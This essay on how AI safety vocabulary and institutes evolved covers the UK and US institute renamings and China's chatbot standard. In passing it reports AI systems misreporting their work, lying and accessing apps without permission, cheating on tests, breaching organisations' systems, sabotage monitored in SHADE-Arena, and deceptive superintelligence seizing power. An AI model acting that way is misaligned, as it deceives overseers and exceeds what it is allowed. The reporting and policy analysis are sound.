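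OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Some coverage used stronger words. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) suggests outright fraud in its headline, but Jain's description in the Journal could also cover a model that skips a step and doesn't mention it.

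A benchmark of single questions probably wouldn't reveal either problem. To find out whether a model reports its work honestly, testers have to give it work to do and compare its account with a record of what happened. Deciding when a model should ask permission involves much the same trade-off as deciding when it should refuse, because a model that asks before every step is as tiresome as one that turns down harmless questions. But to decide when it should ask, a developer has to know what the user has authorised, and a list of forbidden subjects doesn't include that information.

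## New names chosen by researchers

Teaching a chatbot to refuse slurs does little to stop a model from misreporting its own work, so people who study misreporting have a reason to want a separate name for that problem. They began looking for one long before ChatGPT.

### "Friendly AI" and "long-term safety"

Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" came first. In 2001 the organisation now called MIRI defined it as the study of how to get helpful and harmless actions from AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, a definition that excluded almost every program of the time.

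The "friendly" in "friendly AI" had nothing to do with a pleasant manner. A reader quoted in *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recalls that the word's ordinary meaning confused people, so Yudkowsky began to talk about "aligned" AI instead.

"Long-term safety" became common after 2015, and apparently no one person coined it. It separated worries about superintelligence from "short-term" ones, such as driverless cars crashing. Krueger objects that this grouped bias research with driverless-car safety, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. The name also implied that existential risk was far off, which is wrong if, as Krueger thinks, AI with some chance of ending humanity may arrive within a few years.

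### "Alignment"

MIRI's draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Someone from MIRI recalls in the thread that Stuart Russell suggested the word. Another participant later asked Russell, who said he hadn't coined the name. Both accounts may be right, since Russell could have passed on a word he had heard elsewhere. He did use the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay that November, as another forum post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, points out.

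MIRI deliberately used "alignment" instead of "value alignment" because getting a system to learn what people value is only one part of the problem, and MIRI didn't want anyone to mistake it for the whole. Its 2014 agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, so the term didn't cover car crashes, biased loan programs or rude chatbots.

The name took several years to spread. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016, later renaming his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". In 2018 it appeared in the titles of a newsletter and an online research forum. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk.

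### How "alignment" came to include chatbots

By then OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had made alignment a practical problem because it continued text instead of following instructions. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger gives the example of a user who gets the French for "apple" by typing a list of fruits with their French names, ending with "apple" and a blank. The model could already translate the word, but researchers needed alignment methods to make it respond to a plain request. Problems that other AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to the field.

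The meaning of "alignment" also changed. It originally meant getting an AI system to *want* to do what people want, but many researchers came to use it for getting a language model to *do* what people want. The newer sense is broader because it also covers failures caused by lack of ability, such as a chatbot mistranslating a word it never learned.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) shows how far the centre of the field has moved. It begins with four "seed papers" that it describes as highly influential in defining technical alignment. One is the 2017 paper with the simulated backflip, and the other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about training language models as assistants. MIRI's agenda isn't among them. The researchers chose the four partly because each had more than 1,000 citations, a criterion that favours widely used methods.

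"Alignment" now also covers much of what MIRI's definition excluded. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 language technology papers on socially desirable AI behaviour. They used software to group the abstracts by vocabulary, and the groups included 45 papers on bias and stereotypes, 32 on jailbreaks and harmful requests, 25 on adapting a model to individual users, and 17 on factual accuracy and consistency. When people read the abstracts and labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified". A few papers were about humour or wordiness.

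The review can't show what share of all alignment research is like this. Dönmez and Falenska started with 497 alignment papers and kept only those that dealt with text and had a social focus, so they would have dropped much of the work on controlling advanced systems.

Counts from OpenAI's website show when the word became popular there. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted key terms in 424 articles that the company published between December 2015 and July 2025:

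| Year | "Alignment" | "Safe" or "safety" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 121 | 2 |
| 2020 | 4 | 27 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 2022 | 57 | 64 | 0 |
| 2023 | 37 | 384 | 1 |
| 2024 | 40 | 687 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 18 | 322 | 3 |

Use of "alignment" rose sharply in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, when the word was nearly as common as "safe". But it never replaced the older word, and in 2024 OpenAI used "safe" 17 times as often as "alignment". The company also changed the label on one article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

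These are raw totals, so they partly reflect how much OpenAI published, and they count all meanings together. But one of the common phrases was "deliberative alignment", OpenAI's name for training a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Many of those policies are about what a chatbot may say. Broader counts are less useful. Language Log found slightly fewer search results for "alignment" in 2020–2024 than in the previous five years, but that search included every sense of the word.

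Krueger thinks the loose use of "alignment" makes AI seem safer than it is. When a company calls a model "aligned", it may only mean that the model seems well behaved, but finding out whether a system is trustworthy is a separate and possibly harder problem. The company may also mean that the model follows instructions, as a translation app does, which is much less than having values good enough to act unsupervised.

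Methods that work on current models may fail on much smarter ones, which could deceive their testers. Researchers call this problem "superalignment", which means nearly what "alignment" meant in 2014. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it within a year.

An older use of "alignment" suits chatbots better. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "alignment" between what people do and what their culture expects, which, according to Language Log, is exactly the present AI meaning. This sense fits a model that avoids slurs and apologises for mistakes, but a superintelligence could meet every cultural expectation while waiting for a chance to seize power.

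"Safety" can now sound more extreme than "alignment." A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He observes that "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety, though people also use it for a broader set of concerns.

### "Existential safety"

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, added a word to "safety" instead of replacing it. They limited their subject to human extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters. A diagram near the start of the report shows how existential safety relates to AI safety and AI ethics, based on three claims:

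- The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence.
- Solving their safety problems could still help later. A method that stops driverless cars from killing people might also work on far more powerful systems, but a method that doesn't carry over could create false confidence.
- Fairness, accountability and transparency are mostly not safety problems, because they don't directly endanger people's bodies or property. They could become matters of existential safety if AI gained much more influence over the world.

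So for Critch and Krueger, research on fairness could help prevent extinction without being safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call the same research AI safety even if it didn't affect the risk of extinction.

Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions, many of which other people were likely to pursue for unrelated reasons. Their term, "existential safety", therefore refers to a goal rather than a type of work, which makes it harder to apply loosely. A company that makes its chatbot more polite can easily call this alignment, but to call it existential safety, the company would have to explain how politeness reduces the risk of extinction.

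Krueger says people popularised the name to fight the dilution of "AI safety", and it had some success among specialists. But Yarin Gal, who was a research director at the British institute alongside Krueger, described his own field as "AI safety", without adding "existential". *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "AGI existential safety" the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms.

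The term is still long, and people who shorten it are likely to end up with "AI safety" again. "Existential" is also less precise than it looks, because many people use it for any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including losses that people would survive.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism" and "frontier safety"

According to the essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term that was very hard to misunderstand. It excludes biased loans, slurs and lost jobs. Read literally, it even excludes a disaster that kills half of humanity. MIRI (2023) used the term in a March post on its website about a neglected kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". It may have added "alignment" in brackets because even its own readers might need the familiar word.

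The name has the advantage of making the stakes personal. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, a blogger who sometimes identifies as a "doomer" accepts that the pitch isn't about longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future matter enormously. The blogger thinks that's fine. People can object to being killed without caring about the distant future. But the word sounds like a joke, and it would look odd on a grant application or a government office door. Few people outside the original circle have adopted it.

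"Frontier safety" is a much more respectable name and came largely from companies and governments. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Both documents were about severe risks, but the word "frontier" refers only to the models covered, not the harms. Testing the newest chatbot for stereotypes could therefore count as frontier safety, while studying the misuse of an older, downloadable model might not.

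### Does a successful name always widen?

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes how people who feared extinction called their work "AI safety" until groups with smaller concerns took over the name, and how the same thing then happened to "alignment".

The meaning of "alignment" widened after the term caught on, in large part because of product work. Alignment researchers did some of this themselves. Christiano and the Anthropic researchers who wanted a "harmless" assistant were applying their own methods to language models. Some of the term's original users also kept it, including Soares, who still preferred it to "safety" in 2022.

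The other names don't fit the cycle. Yudkowsky dropped "Friendly AI" because it confused people, and "existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism" have kept their narrow meanings but haven't become widely popular. Only "safety" and "alignment" clearly fit, and they are closely connected, because some of the same companies broadened both words in the same years to describe the same chatbots. Two cases are too few to show that every successful name will take on a broader meaning.

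*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that ambiguous words persist in AI because they are useful. To the public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity. In a technical paper, it may mean only that a model gets high scores from a reward model. A company can benefit from the first meaning and retreat to the second if challenged. The paper adds that nobody has to plan this, because the industry's incentives reward such words.

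Their theory fits Krueger's complaint that every confusion about "alignment" makes AI look safer. It may also explain why companies show little interest in "notkilleveryoneism", which has no modest technical meaning that they could claim to intend. It is less convincing about how the meaning of "alignment" began to widen. The researchers who brought alignment methods to chatbots had an honest reason to keep the name, and some of them, including Christiano, disliked the result.

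### The case for and against "AI security"

Krueger reports that some people have rebranded their work as "AI security" because opponents of regulation had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness". The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike the other names, "AI security" is also used by an established profession that protects computer systems from attack.

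Its supporters like how security engineers think. Machine-learning researchers usually report how often a system fails on a set of test prompts, whereas security engineers assume that somebody will look for the failures. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 harmful requests, an attacker needs only the one that gets through, and can then reuse or share it. This thinking suits research on catastrophe, where a single successful attack may be enough to cause one. Some supporters would therefore prefer that AI companies hire security specialists rather than more people with doctorates in machine learning.

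The word "security" also carries more weight with governments. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) links the British name change to a growing view of AI as a form of national power. It adds that some people had come to think of "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. A minister can probably defend a budget for stopping cyberattacks more easily than one that voters associate with emotional harm.

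The word "security" may not fit all of this research. Lin and colleagues say a security problem has three parts: something valuable, an adversary who means to cause harm, and a weakness the adversary can exploit. All three are present when a terrorist tricks a model into bypassing its filters to get instructions for making a pathogen. If the model has no filters and answers the request, the terrorist still intends harm but has not attacked the AI system.

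The original worry about superintelligence fits even less well. A system can pursue the wrong goal because its developers made a mistake, without any attacker being involved, and Lin and colleagues classify this danger as safety even when it threatens human existence. They think the distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of problem need different tools and often different experts. For example, a driverless car that is safe in normal traffic can be easy to hack, and a medical system can give biased advice even if it is well protected against hackers.

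The Center for AI Policy similarly objects to focusing on misuse alone, which it compares to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. It expects people to delegate more and more decisions to AI, including in water supply, electricity grids, financial markets and war, where a malfunction could be devastating.

Supporters can reply that a deceptive model is an adversary, so security methods can help even when no human intends harm. Companies already protect themselves against dishonest employees by limiting their access and monitoring their work, and AI researchers can do the same with a model they don't trust. SHADE-Arena tests this approach by having a second model watch the first for sabotage.

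The new names don't cover everything, however. Claude models breached the security of real organisations during security exercises, although no outsider had manipulated the models. Better monitoring might have stopped the models sooner, but alignment research was still needed to work out why they reasoned so badly.

The Center for AI Policy has no strong preference about the name. It said American policymakers could copy the British one as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and technical failures. Lin and colleagues want to keep both "safety" and "security", and they cite arguments that AI should learn from aviation and nuclear power, where people often treat accidents and attacks separately.

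The meaning of "security" could widen too, as that of "safety" did. For example, many office firewalls block pornography, games and hate speech, which have little to do with keeping intruders out.

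## What changed when governments dropped the word "safety"

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The two cases are limited evidence of whether a new name can keep catastrophic-risk research out of political trouble, because both governments also changed the institutes' duties around the same time.

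### Britain drops bias

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the new institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute did look at some of the social harms, including whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). It also invited grant applications on these subjects.

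Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later Kyle explained the decision to Parliament in two documents that aren't quite consistent. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which sounds like a decision about its future. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

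The statement is defensible if "centre on" means "is mainly about". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start. *Our First Year*, the institute's review by Ilott and Leung, supports his claim. It predates the renaming and opens with warnings about catastrophic harm and cyber-attacks. But the institute's founding remit included bias, so dropping it was a real change.

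The phrase "deciding what counts as bias" also makes all bias sound like a matter of opinion. That is fair for pictures of engineers, but not for job references that get weaker when the name changes.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had helped write its 2023 call for a broad definition of safety, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" because the UK AI Security Institute's new scope left no room for work on biased AI. He pointed to bias scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that ignoring the problem could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear who would now deal with harms the government had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute.

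Kyle answered in his letter that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the assurance work is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

This is only a partial answer, because these programmes may lack the institute's access to models. According to its website, the AI Security Institute has "priority access to top models", and it tests some of them before the public can use them. A team with a grant to develop a fairer hiring program probably couldn't get an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic and check it for bias. Losing access may therefore have hurt British bias researchers more than losing money.

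Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, had a different objection. He called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and worried about the data companies use to train their models. If the government stopped paying attention to that data, he said, it might leave the decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. But the institute never had the power to make those decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't even compel a company to share a model.

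### What "security" included

Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. In the same week, both countries had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The timing is consistent with that view, though the United States didn't rename its own institute for another four months.

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok", but Kyle's letter to Onwurah suggests that it still was. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. The minister who chose the word "security" was therefore applying it to loss of control, which Lin and colleagues classify as a safety problem because it can happen without an attacker.

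Kyle also applied the word "security" to ordinary crime. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Trust-and-safety teams at internet companies have dealt with fraud and child exploitation for years.

Under its new name, the institute therefore worked on more than catastrophes. It kept or gained work on harms, large and small, that nearly everyone wants the government to prevent, and lost a subject that people argue about.

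### The American research agreement

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lost the word "safety" in stages. In August 2024, NIST (2024) said the institute's purpose was "to advance the science of AI safety". After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order behind the institute but left the institute in place.

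In March, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, NIST sent its outside research partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a report by the technology magazine WIRED, describes the main changes:

- NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners.
- It also removed the development of tools for tracing where content comes from and for labelling AI-generated material.
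- It asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".
- It asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

Smith (2025) criticised the new agreement as short-sighted and said the previous one had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. So NIST replaced one kind of bias mitigation with another. A standards agency can reasonably check whether a chatbot favours one political side, and Stray and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure this. But researchers can do that and still check for discrimination.

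The removal of "AI safety" is harder to explain as a reaction to diversity politics, because much of the institute's safety work was about weapons and cyber-attacks. Whoever revised the agreement may have associated "safety" with "fairness", or may have wanted less of both. WIRED couldn't establish who was behind the changes or whether they would much affect most researchers' work.

One researcher, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, expected AI to become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, was less surprised. She thought the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House and said that rewriting the plan had been "necessary to continue to exist". Her account is the most direct evidence that the new language protected the institute, though she was a partner, not one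 of the officials who made the decision.

A letter from that month gives some idea of what conservatives suspected the institute of doing. On 7 March, ADF (2025), a conservative legal group, requested documents from the institute and its research consortium that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", or that used "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI" or "model". None of the search terms was about weapons or loss of control.

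### Lutnick and "censorship"

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. "For far too long", he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, 2025).

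Lutnick's statement, as quoted, gives no example of censorship, so it is hard to tell what he had in mind. The old institute relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and couldn't ban any chatbot output. The most likely candidates are its work on bias and on labelling AI-generated content, but NIST had already cut both from the research agreement in March.

The complaint is also odd given the new body's job, which is largely about national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick said CAISI would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had worked on all of these under Biden. Lutnick therefore used a complaint about content moderation to introduce a change that left most of the catastrophic-risk testing in place.

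People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvão and colleagues thought the change put speed and competition ahead of accountability. They thought security work is easier to measure but may be too narrow, while "safety" implies a broader effort to reduce harm, including long-term and catastrophic harm.

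They also analysed 10,068 public comments on plans for Trump's AI Action Plan. Nearly 94% of the comments from civil society focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. That is good evidence of what organised groups wanted, but people who answer a government consultation aren't a representative sample of the public.

NIST's web page for CAISI, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a still newer name and lists the center's current duties. The table compares each institute's tasks before and after its first renaming.

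| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Testing for help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons; studying risks from the models themselves | Testing for help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons; writing guidelines on how to test models |
| Dropped | Bias | Fairness and discrimination; tracing and labelling AI-generated content |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; a leading role in testing models from any country | Comparing American and rival systems; looking for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' systems; opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |

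The American list omits "ideological bias", which NIST had asked its partners to prioritise only three months before the renaming. It also omits loss of control, and it mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in systems from rival countries. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude much of the research on future AI, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe before it happens.

### A third name

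The American body changed its name again in 2026. Trump began a campaign in September to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes how far officials took the campaign. On 13 November, when a reported telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", and then said he couldn't rule anything out.

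This second renaming seems to have changed only the words. Lutnick's 2025 statement referred to "adversaries' AI systems", and NIST's page now has "adversaries' SI systems" in almost the same sentence. Both list the same three "demonstrable risks". A government can evidently rename an institute without changing its work, so the losses of 2025 came from decisions separate from the name change.

The new name makes one old term less useful, because on NIST's page it covers any commercial AI system, not just the superhuman ones Bostrom worried about.

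### What Britain's institute has done since

Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to work on catastrophic risks. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In some aspects of chemistry and biology, the models far surpassed experts with doctorates, and testers could still get past every model's safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

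The same research looked at loss of control. Greenberg reported for the news site Digit that testers had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In the year since, Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems. Still, the research shows that the institute was studying the danger Meyer thought it had dropped. Its website also lists alignment and control among its subjects, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

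Research on persuasion also continued, although it is close to the work on manipulating public opinion that Meyer had listed among the social harms. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

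Persuasion fits the new name more easily than bias does. When Kyle announced the change, he spoke of people who might use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values and way of life". A foreign government could use a persuasive chatbot that way, but a biased program can write worse references for some applicants even when no one intends harm.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective", noting that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and that safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools. They are less confident about its future, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies may be less willing to share an unreleased model with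 an institute that could become their regulator.

It doesn't seem to have lost standing within government. In October 2026 it announced new measures with the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### A harder year in Washington

The American body has had a much harder time. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been doing the job in addition to his own.

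In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it or say what the tests would measure (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

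In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press they worried the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

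The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST lists a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task, open for public comment until February 2027. It also lists advice on handling incidents while developers train or test a model, and the centre's research blog has a post about AI agents that cheat on tests. In October, Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

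NIST has also published assessments of particular models. One covers GLM-5.2, which came out about a week after the reported ban on such reports. But GLM-5.2 is Chinese, as is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April. The public seems to have lost the centre's assessments of the leading American models, which are also the most capable.

The centre's list of duties doesn't mention loss of control, but the guidance on incidents and the post about cheating both relate to it. So the centre's staff still study the subject to some extent, but they have little money and work under officials who can decide what the public sees.

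### Did the new names protect anything?

In Britain, the new name mostly described catastrophic-risk work that the institute was already doing. Nobody in government seems to have been threatening that work, so its survival is weak evidence on whether the word "security" protects it better than "safety". The new name might still help if a future government were more hostile.

In February 2025, when the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, Fortune (2025) described the US AI safety institute as "effectively done for". It survived, and in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would make it permanent in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Republicans may well have found it easier to support a centre for "standards and innovation" than a safety institute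 that Biden had created.

But the institute also had powerful supporters. Carvão and colleagues report that OpenAI had asked the administration in March 2025 to turn it into a single "front door" for companies dealing with the government, and MacKenzie credited support from both parties and from industry in the statement. Trump had also let the institute continue for months under its old name. The new name may have helped it survive, but nobody can say whether it would have closed without the change.

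The name didn't protect the institute's budget, leadership or freedom to publish. As far as the reports show, its problems in 2026 were about who in government should control information on powerful models, not about slurs or diversity, and that dispute would have arisen whatever the institute was called. Calling the work national security may even have made secrecy easier to justify.

People also kept using "safety" to describe the institute after the change. In 2026 Stanciuc's headline called it "America's AI safety agency", and the Associated Press called it the "US center for AI safety". Roll Call's headline used "AI security center", although "security" has never been in the institute's name. Readers probably understand "safety" or "security" faster than they understand what a centre for standards and innovation does.

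Bias research fared worst because both institutes dropped it. In Britain, it still has a place in Kyle's department. The American documents replaced it with work on ideological bias and did not say who would study discrimination instead. A separate budget would have softened the loss, but nobody announced one when the American institute gave up the work.

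## The Chinese word anquan and political content control

China could not easily copy Britain's change of name from "safety" to "security", because one ordinary Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), means both. Chinese writers usually show which meaning they intend by putting another word in front of it:

| Chinese term | Usual English | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Gongneng anquan* | Functional safety | Machines that hurt people when they fail |
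| *Wangluo anquan* | Cybersecurity | Attacks on computers and networks |
| *Neirong anquan* | Content security | Forbidden material, including political material, in media and AI outputs |
| *Zhengzhi anquan* | Political security | Threats to the Communist Party's rule |

The Chinese for "AI safety" is simply "AI *anquan*", which could cover any of these.

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. The word appears twice in the title of China's main standard for chatbots, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In its English version, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used "cybersecurity" for the first and "safety" for the second. CSET explains in a translator's note that the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate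 abuse. But the standard's own English title has "security" where CSET has "safety", and CSET switches to "security" for the rules on software flaws.

CSET's reason is debatable because many of the rules are about what users may deliberately get a chatbot to say, which also made the slur joke hard to classify.

TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, chose "safety" for the English title of another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of an article on AI by China's minister of state security, mostly uses "security". An English reader could think the two documents belong to different fields.

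### The standard's 31 risks

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process of "filing", in which companies register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
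|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
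| Failing sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Much of this list would be familiar to a trust-and-safety team at an American company. It differs in its first category, which is based on the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national values. That category covers subversion and harm to the national image, as well as pornography and the promotion of terrorism, which platforms in many countries restrict.

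Developers apply the list at several stages. Before training, they sample each data source and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They filter the remaining data with tools such as a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update every week.

They also write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so developers choose how to distribute the other 870. At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 risks. This measure is also pass-or-fail, so a breach of business ethics counts as much as a call to violence.

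Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Chinese regulators therefore worry about over-refusal too. A developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics, because the chatbot has to give acceptable answers to some of them.

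The frequent updates suggest that acceptable answers may change. The standard also directs companies to employ people who monitor their service and keep up with national policy.

The list clearly covers the slur joke. It might not cover the biased job references, even though nine of its entries concern discrimination, because testers judge each output separately under the 90% test and the bias appears only when the references are compared. None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, though a tester could probably count instructions for making a pathogen as endangering national security or as content prohibited by law. The list has no entry for a model that cheats on a programming task or escapes its developers' control.

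These standards are strict, but CSET (2025) doubts that Chinese companies will follow all of them while rushing to release new models.

### Catastrophic risk in a separate set of documents

The standard went through several versions, beginning with a preliminary draft in October 2023. According to CSET's notes on the changes, revisions added a check on the hardware and software supply chain, and later more detail on personal information and copyright. The 31 risks in the final version do not include long-term ones. Chinese officials have addressed those in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that TC260 prepares with guidance from the CAC.

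The first version of TC260's framework came out in September 2024. In it, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it was the first to include an explicit scenario of this kind. A year later, Framework 2.0 added that this scenario might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

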